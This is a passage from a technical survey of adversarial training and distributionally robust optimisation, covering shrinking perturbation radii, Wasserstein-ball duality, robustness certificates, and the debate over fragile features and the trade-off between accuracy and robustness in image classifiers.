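The chance association between a useless feature and the noise, averaged over $n$ examples, has size about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The penalty opposing it is about $\varepsilon$ times the mean absolute residual, so the two are similar in size if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Xie and Huo derived the limiting distribution of the weights when $\varepsilon$ shrinks at this and other rates.

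They set $\varepsilon=c/n^\kappa$ and keep the number of features fixed as $n$ grows. For $\kappa>1/2$, the adversary is too weak to change the limiting distribution of the weights. For $\kappa=1/2$, the limiting distribution for a weight whose true value is zero puts positive probability on exactly zero. Perturbations in an $\ell_p$ norm with $1<p<\infty$ do not have this effect. For $\kappa<1/2$, the error is mostly bias and shrinks only as $n^{-\kappa}$.

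With squared loss, normal noise and independent standard normal inputs, the result at $\kappa=1/2$ simplifies. In the limit, a weight whose true value is zero is estimated as exactly zero with the probability that a standard normal variable has absolute value below $c\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80c$. For $c=1$ this probability is 57%. If seven features are useless, as in Xie and Huo's simulation, the probability that all seven weights are estimated as zero is only about 2%. At $c=2$ these probabilities are 89% and 44%.

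Xie and Huo go further and claim that only $\kappa=1/2$ recovers zeros, and that adversarial training selects the wrong set of features with positive probability at every rate. This is wrong for slower rates. With squared loss, the weight on feature $j$ can be zero if

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,x_{ij}\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_i(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1).$$

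If a useless feature is independent of everything else, the left side is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the right side is of order $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the right side is eventually larger, and the useless weights are all exactly zero with probability approaching one. The weights on useful features stay nonzero because $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The drawback of shrinking $\varepsilon$ slowly is therefore bias, at least when the features are independent.

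Xie and Huo's own remedy has two steps. They first fit the model without an adversary, and then let the adversary move feature $j$ by up to $\varepsilon/|\hat w_j|$, where $\hat w_j$ is the weight from the first fit. Features that looked useless face much larger perturbations. They prove that for $0<\kappa<1$ this procedure selects the right features with probability approaching one, and that for $1/2<\kappa<1$ the weights also have no asymptotic bias. The table gives the Euclidean distance from the estimated weights to the true ones in simulations with ten features and $c=1$:

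| Training | Linear regression, $n=1{,}000$ | Logistic regression, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$ | 0.242 | 0.092 |
| $\varepsilon=n^{-1/2}$ | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| $\varepsilon=n^{-1}$ | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| Two-step, $\varepsilon=n^{-2/3}$ | 0.025 | 0.014 |

A shrinking radius makes sense when the adversary is only a device for preventing overfitting. A real attacker doesn't become weaker because the defender has collected more data, so a defence needs a fixed radius.

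### Worst cases over distributions

Per-example and shared budgets are both special cases of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. Here the set is a Wasserstein ball around the training data. The $p$-Wasserstein distance $W_p$ measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. It is the $p$th root of the average of $(\text{distance moved})^p$, under the plan that minimises this average. For $p=\infty$ it is the longest distance that any mass has to move. If mass cannot move between labels, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ with $p=\infty$ lets each training example move by up to $\varepsilon$, and minimising the worst-case loss over this ball is adversarial training. For finite $p$, the ball limits only the average of $(\text{distance moved})^p$, so the examples share a budget.

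The worst case ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula reduces it to one number $\lambda$ and a separate search around each example. For finite $p$,

$$\max_{W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(\ell(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ penalises movement. One half of the proof, the upper bound, is short. Under any plan that turns $P$ into $Q$ within the budget, the expected loss equals the expected value of $\ell(x')-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p$ plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\|x'-x\|^p$. The first part is at most the expectation of the inner maximum, and the second is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$. Every choice of $\lambda$ therefore gives a valid upper bound, though not necessarily the tightest.

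*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) allows more general transport costs. The per-example budget corresponds to a cost of zero up to distance $\varepsilon$ and infinity beyond it. Softer costs are finite outside the ball, so a perturbation leaves it only when the extra loss outweighs the transport cost. Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which training with soft costs improved robustness.

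### From the square-root Lasso to adversarial regression

In September 2026, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, gave the worst-case squared loss of a linear model for every $p$ from 2 to infinity:

$$V_p(w)=\max_{t}\;\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge0,\;\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

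For $p=\infty$, the constraint becomes $t_i\le\varepsilon$ for every $i$, so the adversary behaves as in adversarial training, except that it can choose how far to move each example.

A distribution in the ball could also split an example's mass and move the pieces by different distances, but this gains nothing when $p\ge2$. If moving an example costs $s=t^p$, its worst squared residual is

$$r^2+2|r|\,\|w\|_*\,s^{1/p}+\|w\|_*^2\,s^{2/p}.$$

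This is concave in $s$, so moving all the mass at the average value of $s$ raises the loss at least as much as moving parts of it at different values. For $p<2$, the last term is convex and the worst-case loss is infinite. The adversary can move a small share $q$ of the mass a distance $\varepsilon q^{-1/p}$, which stays within the budget and adds at least $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2\,q^{1-2/p}$ to the loss, and this grows without limit as $q$ goes to zero.

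For $p=2$, the adversary does best by making the shifts proportional to the residuals, and the worst-case loss is

$$V_2(w)=\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)^2.$$

With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, minimising this is the same as solving the square-root Lasso, an equivalence that Stefansson and colleagues credit to Blanchet and colleagues (2019). Suppose, for example, that there are two residuals, of sizes 1 and 3, and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.5$. The clean loss is 5, and the adversary can raise it as follows:

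| Budget | Increase in the residual of 1 | Increase in the residual of 3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, $p=2$ | 0.22 | 0.67 | 7.49 |
| Shared, $p=3$ | 0.36 | 0.59 | 7.36 |
| Per example, $p=\infty$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.25 |

The shared budgets also allow equal shifts, so their worst case can't be lower. Expanding the squares shows that the two ends of the family differ only in the middle term. The per-example loss is $5+2(0.5)(2)+0.25$, where 2 is the mean absolute residual. The loss for $p=2$ is $5+2(0.5)(2.236)+0.25$, where 2.236 is the root-mean-square residual. The two losses would be equal if all residuals had the same size. In the outlier example from the first section, the residuals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, so the mean is 2.8 and the root mean square is 4.56. A single outlier therefore increases the penalty on the weights much more under the shared budget.

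Stefansson and colleagues show that several properties of the two ends hold for the whole family. With bounded inputs and normal noise, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, chosen without knowing the noise level, gives a squared prediction error of order $1/\sqrt n$ at the training inputs. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the error improves to order $1/n$ if few of the true weights are nonzero and the data satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. This requires $\|Xv\|_2\ge\kappa_0\sqrt n\,\|v\|_2$ for some fixed $\kappa_0>0$ and every $v$ concentrated on a few features. It fails if, for instance, two features are nearly identical, because it is then impossible to tell from the data which of them should get the weight.

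The thresholds carry over too. Zero weights are optimal when $\varepsilon\ge\|X^\top y\|/(n^{1/p}\|y\|_q)$, with $1/p+1/q=1$. In the example with inputs 3 and 4, this threshold is 3.52 for $p=2$ and 3.62 for $p=\infty$. The interpolation threshold is the same for every $p>2$ and usually higher for $p=2$.

In simulations with $p=2$, 3, 6 and infinity, the errors fell at the predicted rates. Stefansson and colleagues note that their bounds depend only mildly on $p$, but these are upper bounds, so the choice of $p$ could still matter a lot for some data. So far, there is little evidence that giving each example its own budget matters for estimating a linear regression.

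### Certificates for neural networks

For a neural network, the search around each example in the dual formula is in general no easier than the inner maximisation of adversarial training. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make it easy by fixing the price $\lambda$ instead of the radius. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, they minimise the average over training examples of

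$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big\{\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

Suppose the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input is at most $M$ in every direction. Subtracting $\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$ lowers every second derivative by $2\lambda$, so for $\lambda>M/2$ the expression in braces is strongly concave. Gradient ascent then finds its unique maximiser quickly. Because the maximiser is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient of $\varphi_\lambda$, and a parameter step can't fail as it does in the counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary. Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, up to an error from inexact ascent.

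This argument needs a smooth loss, and hence smooth activation functions. With rectified linear units, the slope can jump, so no finite $M$ exists. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation in this case is NP-hard.

If moving a single input by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\delta+2\delta^2$, then $M=4$. The adversary maximises this rise minus a penalty $\lambda\delta^2$. With $\lambda=7$ the objective is $\delta-5\delta^2$, which has a maximum of 0.05 at $\delta=0.1$. With $\lambda=2.5$ the adversary moves the input ten times as far, to $\delta=1$. At $\lambda=2$ or below there is no maximum, because the loss rises faster than the penalty.

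The certificate comes from the easy half of the duality proof. If $\rho$ limits the average squared distance moved, then for any $\lambda$ the worst expected loss is at most

$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

In the example with $\lambda=7$ and $\rho=0.01$, the bound on the rise in loss is $0.07+0.05=0.12$, which equals the rise at $\delta=0.1$. For $\rho=0.04$ the bound is 0.33, and the true worst-case rise is 0.28. The certificate is valid at every radius but exact only at the distance that training moved the examples. With $\rho=\varepsilon^2$ it also covers an adversary who moves every example by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean norm. But it bounds the average loss, so it can't guarantee the answer on any particular image.

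The bound applies to distributions near the training sample. To cover the distribution the sample came from, Sinha and colleagues add a term that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the set of possible models. They concede that this term can be prohibitively large for deep networks, and leave it out when they plot the certificate. Calculating the bound on a separate test set avoids the term, but the guarantee then covers only distributions near that test set.

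Birrell and Shen prove a related result for a fixed radius, which covers per-example budgets and their soft versions. For losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the optimal worst-case loss in the population exceeds that in the sample by more than $2D_n+0.02$ with probability at most 0.0003. Here $D_n$ again measures the complexity of the set of models, so the guarantee is useful only if $D_n$ is small.

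A more basic limitation is that the certificate covers only small perturbations. The adversary can leave an example where it is, so at the maximum $\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$ can't exceed the rise in loss. With $\lambda>M/2$, the squared distance is less than $2/M$ times that rise. If $M=200$ and the loss can rise by at most 1, the adversary moves no example further than 0.1. So if a network's loss curves sharply, its certificate is exact only at very short distances.

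Sinha and colleagues reached this limit on MNIST. With $\lambda\approx0.37$, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to allow larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. Where it fails, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one, and the calculated bound may then be too low. They say that with large budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

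All the methods they compared had at least 99% clean accuracy on MNIST. Their method matched or outperformed PGD training against small perturbations but did worse against large ones, especially in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The guarantee doesn't extend to an $\ell_\infty$ cost. The $\ell_\infty$ norm doesn't change when a pixel other than the most perturbed one moves slightly, so subtracting its square doesn't change the curvature in most directions.

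## Features that predict well but are easily perturbed, and the cost in accuracy, from 2018

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proposed an explanation that would hold even with unlimited data. A small perturbation may be able to reverse the patterns that best predict the label, in which case a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

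### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

They prove this for an artificial distribution. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, which are independent normal variables with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

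The average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is correct with probability 99.87%. If an adversary moves each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, the mean of the average becomes $-0.03y$ and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the perturbation, because changing that sign takes a shift of at least 1.

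No classifier can have both advantages. After the shift, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Let $e_a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $e_d$ its error rate on those where it disagrees. A perturbed example of the first kind looks like a clean example of the second kind with the opposite label, so the classifier gets it right only when it would get the clean one wrong. The same holds with the two kinds exchanged. Hence

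$$\text{clean error}=p\,e_a+(1-p)\,e_d,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}\le p\,e_d+(1-p)\,e_a\le\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Adversarial training favours the strong feature. For a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, the adversary subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the score margin. A weight $w_i>0$ on a weak feature raises the average score margin by $0.03w_i$ but raises the subtracted term by $0.06w_i$, a net reduction of $0.03w_i$. The feature also adds noise, so its best weight is zero. (The published proof has the sign of this difference reversed, but the conclusion is right.) Each unit of weight on the strong feature adds a net $0.9-0.06=0.84$ to the average margin. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.87 points and raises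 robust accuracy by almost 95 points.

This is the same rule as in the game of Balcan and colleagues, where the classifier at equilibrium ignores every feature whose mean is no larger than $\varepsilon$. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on the radius. Against perturbations of 0.01, averaging the weak features would still be 97.7% accurate, better than the strong feature, so there would be no reason to drop them.

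### The cost on real images

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ radii. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 99.31% and 92.20%. They also trained on batches in which half the examples were unperturbed.

| Data and radius | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Half and half: clean | Half and half: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 99.43% | 95.29% |
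| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 99.17% | 89.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Clean accuracy drops further as the radius grows, and on CIFAR-10 the clean accuracy gained from mixed batches is mostly offset by lost robustness. On MNIST at radius 0.3, however, mixed batches recover 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lose only 0.4 points of robustness, so some of the drop in clean accuracy there was avoidable.

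Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but generally lowered it with the full training sets. This may help explain why the early papers, which worked largely with MNIST, reported improvements. Perturbed copies are useful extra data when examples are scarce. With plentiful data, an ordinary network can learn the weak patterns reliably, and adversarial training prevents it from using them.

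Linear classifiers that separate the digits 5 and 7 behaved as the model predicts. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, sometimes more robust than the adversarially trained one. At least one of the accuracies printed for this experiment must be wrong, because the adversarially trained classifier is listed with 70.05% clean and 74.65% robust test accuracy, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

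There is also some evidence from networks without adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones had adversarial examples closer to the original images. Its fitted curve for the $\ell_\infty$ norm implies that going from 60% to 80% accuracy reduces this distance to about a third of its original value. But these networks differed in many other ways, and their training did not discourage the use of fragile features.

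### Training sets with the features separated

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues looked for fragile but useful patterns in real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if this expectation stays positive when an adversary chooses the perturbation of each input to minimise $yf$. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but not under attack. In the artificial distribution, each weak feature has a usefulness of about 0.03, which the adversary changes to about $-0.03$.

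Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. To build a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, they took a network trained adversarially with Euclidean radius 0.5. For each training image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to $x$. The result kept the label of $x$. Features that the robust network ignores come mostly from the starting image, whose content has nothing to do with the label, so they no longer help to predict it. As a control, they built a second data set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both data sets without any adversary, and tested them on the real test images:

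| Training | Clean | Robust, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust data set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control data set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust data set gave substantial robustness, which persisted under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. The resulting model was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the constructed images differ from real ones. On unseen images constructed in the same way, its robust accuracy at radius 0.25 was 62.49%.

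A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for accurate classification. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean norm so that an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image with that label. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the label of the next class, compared with 10% for guessing.

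The version with shifted labels is more striking because the visible content of each image consistently matches the wrong label. A network that learnt from this content would classify every dog as a frog and score close to zero on the real test set. The trained network agreed with the shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations instead, the result reversed, and the network trained on those images agreed with the true labels on 5.8% of test images and with the shifted labels on 65.5%.

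The same idea gives another explanation of why adversarial examples transfer: different networks learn the same fragile features. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to a shared linear component. Of five architectures, those that learnt most from the mislabelled images were also the most easily fooled by perturbations made for the original network.

### A case with two Gaussian classes

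Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what the adversary changes when the two classes are normal distributions with means $\pm\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training gives a linear classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For small Euclidean perturbations, and after a slight relaxation of the problem, robust training learns the same means but replaces $\Sigma$ by

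$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the radius. The added terms matter most in directions where the data vary little.

Suppose one feature has mean $y$ and variance 1, and another has mean $0.2y$ and variance 0.01. The second is the better predictor, but its values for the two classes lie close together. Ordinary training gives the features weights of 1 and 20. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, robust training gives them weights of 0.84 and 1.46. Clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 90.8%, while the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary grows from 0.25 to 0.67. Robust training loses some accuracy here too, but the radius controls how much, and the second feature keeps some of its weight.

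### Objections and replies

Six commentaries followed in the online journal *Distill*, and some of them challenged the interpretation of the mislabelled data. Gabriel Goh, in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), pointed out that a perturbation can also strengthen robust features slightly. When the wrong labels are random, robust features start out uncorrelated with the label, so even a slight change produces a small correlation that a network can learn from. The objection is sound for that data set, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that it doesn't apply to the shifted labels. There the robust features start out strongly correlated with the wrong answer, and a small perturbation can't reverse that correlation.

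*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify the real test set from a completely mislabelled training set of unaltered images. Wallace regards the result with adversarial perturbations as a special case of learning from another model's errors, and Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison. If a model mistakes a horse on green grass for a frog, the wrong label still conveys that frogs tend to appear against green. They argue that adversarial perturbations pass on useful features in the same way, which could not happen if the perturbations affected only meaningless quirks of one network.

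Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network. His attack lowers the target network's loss on the wrong label while keeping the loss of ten other networks low on the right one. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 it fooled the target on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD, but a newly trained network made the same mistake on only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on these images with shifted labels reached 2.5% accuracy on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

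He also gave an example in which fragile features do not cause the fragility. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds robustly up to a perturbation radius of 0.9. A deep network is trained on 10,000 such images until it fits nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changes its prediction on almost every test image. This fragility comes from memorising the wrong labels, since the same network is robust after a single pass through the data.

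Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs such as overfitting won't remove the problem. The objections don't refute this claim. Engstrom and colleagues also argue that networks rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones when the two conflict. This second claim depends more on the attack. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD perturbations, the new network's predictions matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones under $\ell_2$ perturbations (33.2% against 27.3%), but less often under $\ell_\infty$ (23.7% against 40.4%).

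The formal definition of a feature is a weaker point because it allows a "non-robust feature" that is just a robust one with a useless, fragile term added. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for this reason. Engstrom and colleagues concede that it permits such cases but answer that the experiment excludes them. In such a case, perturbing the image would flip only the useless term, and a network trained on the result would learn the wrong labels.

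### What adversarial training changes inside a network

The features are fixed in the models above, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, ask how gradient descent arrives at fragile weights. In their data model, each input is the sum of a few directions from a large perpendicular set, plus noise, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the active directions. They train a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units from random initial weights.

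Ideally, a hidden unit responds only to its own direction. Ordinary training also gives it a very small weight on each of many other directions, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. Suppose there are 10,000 directions, and 25 of them are active in each input with size 1. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that contains every direction with a coefficient of $\pm0.01$, and suppose each unit's weights are its own direction plus $0.5u$. On a clean input, the mixture adds at most $0.5\times25\times0.01=0.125$ to the unit's response. If the threshold is 0.2, a unit whose own direction is absent does not respond, so the mixture does little harm. But a perturbation of length 1 along $u$ adds about 0.5 to every unit, and nearly all 10,000 respond. Without the mixture, each unit would change by only 0.01, far below the threshold.

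They prove that, in this setting, ordinary training produces a network with nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robustness to perturbations of a certain small radius. Adversarial training, even with a single gradient step as its attack, removes enough of the mixtures to make the network robust to every perturbation of that radius. They also prove that linear classifiers can't achieve this, however they are trained. A linear score has no threshold, so it adds up all the tiny changes.

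Here the network can become robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy, because the mixtures were never needed for prediction. The mixtures that feature purification removes are therefore closer to Nakkiran's "bugs" than to the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Real networks may well have both problems.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse the case where non-robust features are useful. Each input consists of patches, with strong robust features in a few patches and weak non-robust features in many. They prove that gradient descent on clean examples makes a two-layer convolutional network learn mainly the non-robust features, because the many weak signals together dominate the gradient. Training on perturbed examples suppresses those features and strengthens the robust ones. The earlier proof for the weak-feature model compared only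 the final minimisers, while this analysis also covers the learning process.

Both theorems concern two-layer networks and data whose features are known directions chosen in advance. Deep networks build their features layer by layer from images whose features aren't known in advance. Both papers report experiments on CIFAR-10 and similar data that agree with their theories, but this agreement doesn't show how much of a real network's fragility comes from either source. Visual evidence does suggest, though, that adversarial training changes the features. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of robust networks follow edges and other visible structures, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Large perturbations of a robust network's input often made the image resemble another class.

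### Natural error and boundary error

Whatever the source of the conflict, a training method can let the user choose between the two kinds of accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong on the clean input, or it may be right there but change its answer somewhere within the allowed distance. These cases don't overlap, so

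$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%. One that uses only the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

Their method, TRADES, replaces each error by a loss. Let $\phi$ be a decreasing function of the score margin that is at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, such as the hinge loss. With two labels, the objective is

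$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term bounds the natural error. The second, which doesn't contain the label, bounds the boundary error because the product $f(x)f(x')$ is negative when the clean and perturbed answers differ. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the second term larger whenever the two scores have opposite signs, and so puts more weight on stability.

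For problems with more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy as the first term and $1/\lambda$ times the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and perturbed predictions as the second. The second term is the penalty used in virtual adversarial training, but they find the perturbation with a multi-step search instead of a second-order approximation. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, they report that raising $1/\lambda$ from 1 to 6 lowers clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raises robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

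They illustrate the trade-off by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, because every point is within $\varepsilon$ of the other class. A classifier that always predicts the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The example works only because the classes lie closer together than the perturbation radius.

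### Are the classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested that condition on real images by measuring the distance between the two closest images from different classes. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this distance is 0.212 for CIFAR-10 training images, almost seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. For MNIST it is 0.737, compared with a radius of 0.1.

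A locally stable classifier that gets all these images right then exists. If the two classes $X^+$ and $X^-$ are at least $2r$ apart, define

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,X^+)}{2r}.$$

Moving $x$ changes each of the two distances by at most the distance moved, so $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. Since $f$ is at least 1 on every image in $X^+$, no perturbation smaller than $r$ can make it negative, and the same holds for $X^-$ with the signs reversed. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual radius. The paper concludes that the trade-off isn't inherent in these data sets, and that existing methods either fail to make networks locally stable enough or generalise too poorly.

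The measurement rules out interleaved classes like those in the example of Zhang and colleagues, but not a trade-off caused by weak features, because in high dimensions a finite sample can be well separated even when the class distributions overlap. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the artificial distribution with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair with different labels almost certainly differs by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over 60 times the perturbation of 0.06, and the function $f$ for this sample classifies all of it correctly and robustly. Yet the theorem still holds for fresh examples, on which any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

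If $X^+$ and $X^-$ contain only the training images, the sign of $f$ is the label of the nearest training image, and finding the nearest image in pixel space is a poor way to recognise photographs. The existence proof therefore doesn't show that anyone could learn an accurate and stable classifier from the available data. However, fragile features don't always imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of separated classes in which ordinary training produces a fragile boundary, while robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

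Human vision is better evidence that a system can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues is also compatible with a real trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If some perturbed images no longer fit their labels, the distance between real photographs overestimates how far an image can be changed before its label becomes wrong.

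### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less than it did in 2018. The record network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy only about 1.6 points below that of the ordinary network of Ilyas and colleagues, although this comparison favours adversarial training because the record network was far larger and learnt from far more images. In the decomposition, the record network's natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is 19.97%, so most of its remaining failures under attack are on images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed. Explanations that attribute the remaining gap to sample size concern these failures as well.

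With ordinary amounts of data, the loss of accuracy is still large enough to motivate new methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 could push across the decision boundary. Reducing the perturbations of these images from the usual 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images removed much of the robustness. Standard adversarial training thus seems to include some perturbations that lower clean accuracy without making the network noticeably more robust. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to needlessly complicated boundaries around images already close to another class.

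The order of training may matter too. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) switch from ordinary to adversarial training partway through. They report higher clean accuracy at similar robustness, with 8–25% less computation. If changing the training procedure alone can recover clean accuracy without reducing robustness, then part of the measured loss of clean accuracy comes from the procedure rather than the data. Neither experiment shows how much accuracy would still be lost under the best possible procedure.

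## Why robustness on training data is lost on test data

A network can withstand attacks on nearly all its training images and still fail on many attacked test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it fitted the perturbed training images completely. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without attacks but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% on both training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust learning, and studied a model in which the number of examples needed can be calculated.

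### How many examples robustness needs

In the Gaussian model, the labels $y=\pm1$ are equally likely and the input is $x=y\mu+\sigma z$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$, $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

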